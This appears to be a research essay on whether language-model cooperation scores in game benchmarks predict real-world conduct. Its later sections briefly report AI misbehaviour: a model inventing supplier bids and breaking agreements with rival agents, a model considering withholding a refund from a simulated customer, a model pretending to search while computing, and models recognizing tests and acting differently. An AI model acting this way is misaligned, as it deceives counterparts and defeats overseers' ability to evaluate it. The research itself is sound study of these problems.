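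How language models organize their reasoning can have a large effect on their results. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) compared two sets of reasoning steps on GovSim. In the first, each agent predicted what the others would do and responded accordingly. In the second, each agent used its role and the shared situation to work out how the group should divide the task. The second set raised the total gain from 207 to 400, although the agents had the same information in both.

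### The same payoffs in another story

If a cooperation score measures a disposition, it should stay much the same when researchers change the story and keep the payoffs. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari addressed this problem in a 2023 paper on game structure and contextual framing. Curvo and colleagues later replaced the lake in the fishery game with a shared house where trash piles up. The agents had to remove the trash before the house became unlivable, which required some personal sacrifice. The researchers describe the two games as mathematically equivalent, yet Llama-3-8B lasted two months in the fishery and all twelve in the house, and GPT-4o-mini went from one month to twelve.

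Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models behaved as if averse to losses. They also noticed that agents in the house discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, but never did so in the fishery. A more mundane explanation is that some models tend to name large numbers, which is greedy when catching fish and generous when removing trash. Researchers could test this by asking models how much fish to leave in the lake instead of how much to take.

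Framing also affects newer models. Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would permanently remove one agent from the fishery, sometimes the voter itself. Changing one sentence in the prompt could raise support for the voter's own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Framing mattered most when the lake could not feed everyone, and made a difference of less than 9 percentage points when fish were plentiful. A test run only with plentiful fish would therefore have made the models look much more consistent than they were.

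Translating the prompt has had mixed effects. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that contributions to a public good often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. Curvo and colleagues found no significant difference between Japanese and English in the fishery. Both studies used few runs and older models.

### Poor play can look kind or greedy

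Some of GPT-4o's cooperation in single-round games was bad strategy rather than kindness. Tewolde and colleagues read its reasoning and found that in some cases it recognized that one move was always better but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable". Some of the peaceful agents in Gathering may likewise have been peaceful because they never learned to aim.

In GovSim, poor play has the opposite effect. Restraint raises a player's own payoff there, so a model that can't work out the sustainable catch looks greedy. As models get better at pursuing their own payoffs, they could therefore look less cooperative in single-round dilemmas and more cooperative in the fishery, even if they give others' payoffs the same weight as before.

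A model may predict another player's moves correctly but not use the prediction when choosing its own. Akata and colleagues also tested a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a partner that alternated, it kept choosing its own favourite and matched the partner only half the time, although it could predict the partner's moves. It coordinated better when the prompt asked it to state a prediction before choosing, so its apparent selfishness was at least partly a failure to act on its predictions.

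Researchers could let a single model control all five fishers and see whether it still empties the lake. This would separate skill from motive, as Yasir and colleagues did in their stag hunt.

### Games that models have read about

Language models' training text also contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in this game out of the four dilemmas they studied, and suspect that this may be because it is simple or appears often in the training text. Renaming the moves doesn't fully solve the problem of familiarity, because a model can still recognize the game from the payoffs.

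Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how much models rely on familiar names. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate with a cooperative partner in all ten rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time with the original code, 88.0% with the strategies' names hidden and 84.2% with every name scrambled. The model could therefore follow the logic without the names, but this doesn't show that it would have understood the strategies as well if it had never read about such games.

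If a model cooperates because its training data described Axelrod's tournaments, the cooperation is still real, and anyone who deploys the model gets that learned behavior with it. But a dispute between two companies' purchasing agents won't be presented as a table of payoffs, and the model may not apply what it learned about the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have begun to test separately whether scores in games predict conduct elsewhere.

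### Comparing mechanisms

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, keeps the models and games the same and changes the rules under which the models interact. It covers repetition and three other ways to support cooperation. With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see what each new partner did before. With mediation, they can let a third party choose for them according to a published plan. With contracts, they can agree to pay each other depending on their moves.

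A contract can remove the dilemma. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it can have a similar effect. If it cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does, neither player can gain by refusing to delegate.

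Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, as long as future rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that depend on them. These proofs therefore don't establish which mechanism will work best with actual models. The table gives the average payoff when different models play together, again on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). A model can score above 1 if others pay it under a contract.

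| | All six models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, earlier partners' histories too | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

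A ranking like this should generalize better than a cooperation rate. If the prompt makes every model a little more selfish, all the scores may fall while their order stays the same. But the order is not fully stable even within this experiment. The mechanisms rank in the same order for four of the six models as they do on average. Claude did better with mediation and repetition than with contracts, under which it was sometimes too generous to defectors. GPT-4o did worst with mediation because it often failed to delegate. When the researchers simulated users switching to the most successful models, mediation, contracts and repetition came about equally close to full cooperation.

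For all six models, repetition worked better than either form of reputation, and showing less history worked better than showing more. The models played against each other, so their results are not independent, but both findings are still better supported than the relative ranking of contracts and mediation.

The ranking may also change with the details of each mechanism. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, notes that the agents voted on which contract or mediator to use, but had no way to agree on what should count as bad behaviour under reputation. A reputation system with an agreed standard might do better. The ranking also may not apply to people. The closest human experiment that Tewolde and colleagues found suggests that people give more under indirect reciprocity, as with reputation, than when they deal with the same partner again.

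### Similar groups, different individuals

Researchers who use language models in place of people often check whether the models' group totals match those of people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* shows why this check is not enough. It compared models with people on a regular grid of 625 players and on a network of 604 players in which some had many more neighbours than others.

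As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then settled at similar levels in both networks. The match was only approximate, since on the grid people cooperated 36.8% of the time on average and the models 29.1%. The researchers had tried nine models and chosen the one whose totals came closest to the human data, so some of the agreement comes from that choice.

Individual models matched individual people less well. On the grid, cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the models. In the uneven network, simulated players who cooperated at random, at the average human rate, reproduced the spread of human behaviour better than the language models did. The models also responded differently to their neighbours. After defecting on the grid, they reacted to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the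 models with players who chose at random improved the match for some of the totals but did not correct these responses.

Groups that follow different rules can have the same average rate of cooperation. Suppose everyone in one group cooperates 40% of the time, whatever their neighbours do. In another group, each person's chance of cooperating is 20% plus half the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. That group also settles at 40%, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If a planner then pays a quarter of each group to cooperate every time, cooperation rises to 55% in the first group but to about 64% in the second, because the paid cooperators influence their neighbours. A planner who knew only the original averages could not have predicted this difference.

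Predicting what people will do under new conditions is a better test, as it is for the agents in Clean Up. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human play, and it preregisters predictions for games outside the original experiments' range. If new experiments with people confirm those predictions, the agreement can't come from choosing or adjusting a model to fit the data.

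## Whether play in a game predicts conduct outside it

A cooperation score is most useful if it predicts how a model will behave at work, a property psychologists call predictive validity. People who use games to vet AI agents often assume that the scores have this property, but nobody checked on a large scale until April 2026.

### Six games and a science project

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ten copies of every model played each of six games in two groups of five.

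| Game | What each player does | Behaviour recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in the game, minus their own | Effort |
| Common pool | Takes up to 10 of 100 shared tokens; the rest triple and everyone shares them | Amount taken |
| Common pool with sanctions | Does the same, then can pay to fine members of their own group | Amount taken |
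| Collective risk | Gives tokens for ten rounds; if the total is under 100, everyone may lose their savings | Amount given |
| O-Ring | Takes resources from a shared pool to do good work | Amount taken |
| Public goods | Keeps tokens or gives them to their own group or to everyone | Amount given to own group |

Teams of the same models then wrote scientific reports, for example on faults in sensor data. Four teams of two or three agents prepared the data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote up the results. They could run code and message one another, and they shared a budget of $0.50 to $10 that shrank with every reply. GPT-5.4-mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

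Kumar and colleagues report regression coefficients, not simple correlations. Each figure below is the change in a report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the behaviour, holding the other variables in the equation constant.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Taking from common pool | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 (unclear) |
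| Taking, with sanctions | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Collective-risk giving | +0.002 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| O-Ring taking | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Public-goods giving | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |

The equation also controlled for the models' size, whether they used explicit reasoning, and their scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. It explained about 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. Those percentages include the effect of the controls, so they don't measure how much the games added.

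### Do cooperative models write better reports?

According to the abstract, models that coordinate well in games produce better reports, but the coefficients are mixed. In four of the games (Weakest-Link, public goods and both common pools), it is clear which choice is more cooperative. That choice was associated with a better score in four of the twelve comparisons and a worse score in seven.

The two common-pool games measure nearly the same behaviour, yet their coefficients are large and opposite in sign, as often happens in regression when two predictors overlap. If you add the coefficients, a model one standard deviation greedier in both games should score 0.13 higher on quality, 0.35 higher on completeness and about 0.05 lower on accuracy.

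Only O-Ring taking points the same way for all three outcomes, and it is hard to say what it means. Each player pays for what they take. A group's output is

1000 × (share of the pool left) × (product of its members' takings, each divided by 10),

and everyone earns 20 points if both groups reach 50. If all ten players take 6, output is 54 and each ends up with 14 points. If they all take 5, output is only 23 and each loses 5 points. If they all take 10, they succeed but end up with 10 points each. Taking too little is therefore shirking, and taking too much is waste. Kumar and colleagues interpret high takings as a failure to conserve resources in one place and as withdrawal from joint work in another, which are almost opposites.

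The statistical evidence is also weaker than 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions would normally provide. Game scores differ only between models, so they take 41 values, and the equation has no term for other differences between models. The reports required coding and tool use, but none of the controls measures either. Small models also tended to choose large numbers whatever the game. They took nearly everything they could from the common pool, but they gave about nine tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where one each would have been enough.

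When a prompt in one part of the study asked the same models to think about what others were thinking, they played slightly closer to the best outcome for the group. The same kind of prompt had no clear effect on the accuracy or quality of reports, and raised completeness by only 0.02. Kumar and colleagues claim only a "predictive association", and this result is a good reason not to claim more.

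The science project is a simulation too. The researchers generated the data, and another model graded the reports. When a second judge model also graded some of them, the two judges' accuracy scores correlated at only 0.59. The agents were copies of one model with a common goal, and none of them gained by using up another's budget. At best, the study shows that games predict performance in another artificial task. It has little bearing on how agents from rival companies would treat each other.

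Game scores can also be wrong before anyone uses them to make predictions. In the public goods game, the players' printed instructions give the group size as eight, although it was five. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own earlier benchmark, in which the software recorded default values as if the models had chosen them.

### Surveys and lotteries

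Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, ran a similar test on attitudes to risk. They asked 54 models to answer survey questions about activities such as skydiving, choose between lotteries and sure payments, and give advice on dilemmas that people had written about their own lives. Among the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough for their scores to be meaningful, a model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice was, but its lottery choices did not.

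Models often treated small lotteries as maths problems and chose whatever had the highest expected value, so models with different attitudes gave the same answers. Models could treat a payoff table the same way. If so, a model's move in a prisoner's dilemma may show how it answers exam questions but little about how it would treat a business partner.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy also used the survey to predict the advice of five newer models, and that advice roughly fitted the earlier trend. The study of games and science reports needs a test like this. But the effect on advice was modest, as one more point on the seven-point survey scale went with recommending the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often.

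### Unfamiliar partners

Even generalizing from one game to another can be hard. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents had to agree on a pub with friends, haggle over fruit, decide whether to go on strike, negotiate an alliance between villages or play dilemmas on a reality show.

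Teams could practise on public versions of these scenarios. The organizers then tested the agents with new partners in versions they had not seen. In some tests copies of the agent formed the majority, and in others the agent joined a group of unfamiliar partners. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), and only five agents clearly beat the baseline agent.

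Several participants said their agents had done much better in practice runs, perhaps because they had tuned the agents to the public scenarios. But Gemma sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply, so the low scores are partly due to the model. We can learn little from the contest about today's best models. Its method is still worth copying, because an agent that cooperates only with partners it was designed around may fail with others, as the pricing programs did after rematching.

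### Checking scores against deployment

No published study seems to compare agents' cooperation scores in games with records of how the same agents treated each other in real use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave under pressure, proposes comparing its scores with incident reports in future work. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues searched the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards and found only two on multi-agent systems.

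The closest evidence concerns misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after release. A more traditional test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, covered some of the same categories. When a rate in those categories changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the traditional test 54% of the time.

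Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the predictions were, since some kinds of misbehaviour are probably much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the predictions. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

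The method works because it samples situations that users actually create. To do the same for cooperation, researchers would need logs of agents dealing with one another, so this approach is partly subject to the extrapolator's circle.

Some logs of this kind exist. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses eight months of posts by about 185,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, although it isn't always clear which posts came from people. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a success rate of 6.7% for cooperative tasks there, but warns that the data are preliminary. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agents coordinated little on Moltbook because they had no important task in common, and reports much stronger coordination among agents that had one. The low success rate may therefore be due more to the platform than to the agents.

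Project Vend, the shop that Claude ran for Anthropic, allows a more direct comparison between a simulation and a real setting, though it did not concern cooperation. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, agents could outperform people in the simulation but did much worse in the real shop, mainly because human customers created situations that the simulated ones had not.

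### The case against another prisoner's dilemma

A 2025 proposal that grew out of the Cooperative AI Summer Retreat argued that another prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models was unlikely to help. Simple games are too unlike real settings, but in complex games it is hard to tell whether an agent is uncooperative or just incompetent. The science project has this problem, since a poor report could result from either.

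The proposal also objects that reframing a game can change how a model plays even when the payoffs stay the same, and that the models of the time pursued goals too weakly for "cooperation" to mean much. An agent that cooperates because it can't work out how to exploit its partner provides false reassurance. This last objection is somewhat weaker now. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a profit record in Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with rival agents.

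The remaining objection is that models may recognize a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its behaviour came from evaluations or from real use. It classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of the records from traditional evaluations and 5.4% of those from real conversations. When it wasn't asked, it mentioned being evaluated less often, doing so in its reasoning in 1% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 27% in another.

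A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, or worse if it thinks nobody in the test is real. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described how Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. A prisoner's dilemma with points for payoffs is very easy to recognize as a test, so researchers can't assume either that it understates cooperation or that it overstates it.

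### Measuring properties instead

The retreat proposal recommends measuring separate properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments, how much they value future rewards and how easily others can exploit them. Researchers would also study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. They would then use whole scenarios only to test predictions based on those properties. Researchers can measure one property with many tasks, some of which may be harder for agents to recognize as tests.

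The Concordia contest was a partial test of this proposal. Before it began, the organizers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require, such as persuasion or negotiation. For most labels, agents did worse in the scenarios that had the label. Persuasion was the main skill that distinguished the best agents from the baseline. Predictions based on the labels, scenario types and agents' roles were more accurate than a constant guess, but that is an easy standard to beat. The organizers also inferred each agent's skills from its contest scores, whereas a proper test would measure the skills separately and then use them to predict scores in new scenarios.

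Even accurate measurements may not be enough for a prediction, because the effect of one property can depend on the other agents. Suppose agents promise to cooperate before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If an agent ignores promises, it defects, and a partner that expects this also defects, so the agent gets 1 point. An agent that believes promises and keeps its own gets 3 points from an honest partner and none from a liar. Believing promises therefore scores higher on average only if more than a third of partners are honest.

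An agent's properties can also fail to work together. GPT-4, for example, predicted its partner's moves but did not use the predictions. Properties can also depend on the software around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) found that the same added support for checking information raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. A developer would therefore have to measure the complete agent, including this software.

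Even with these problems, the proposal is no worse than scoring whole games. If a prediction based on properties fails, researchers can look for the missing property or interaction, but if a cooperation rate fails to predict conduct outside the game, they have little to work with. According to the proposal itself, overlooking or misdefining an important property could make earlier analyses obsolete.

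### Agents that do not exist yet

Future agents' conduct is harder to predict because nobody can yet sample their behaviour or check a forecast against their logs. They may also have abilities and options that no current test includes. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across successive GPT-5 models do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind. Much of the cooperativeness of today's models also comes from training them to be helpful and harmless, and a company that trains an agent to bargain may want other traits.

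Trends across current models don't settle whether play in a game predicts conduct outside it, because they could reverse in more capable models. Studies also differ on how reasoning affects cooperation. Kumar and colleagues found that larger models played closer to the best outcome for the group and that explicit reasoning made no clear difference. *SODE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, warns that reasoning models may abandon cooperation for short-term gains, while models trained to follow instructions can be too easy to exploit.

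Fish, Sosa and Murthy found that more capable models had more consistent attitudes to risk, and that models' survey answers predicted their advice better when they reasoned for longer. If the same is true of cooperation, future agents' scores will contain less noise, which may make tests more informative. But more capable agents may also be better at recognizing tests, and a consistent score is of little use if it describes only how an agent behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

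Results that follow from incentives have a better chance of carrying over outside the game than cooperation rates do. For example, under the CoopEval contract that makes a lone defector pay, a player always earns more by cooperating, and neither choice changes what the other player gets. So a selfish agent, a generous one and even one that wants its rival to lose each has a reason to cooperate. This holds however the agent was trained, provided it wants the points, understands the contract and can't avoid paying.
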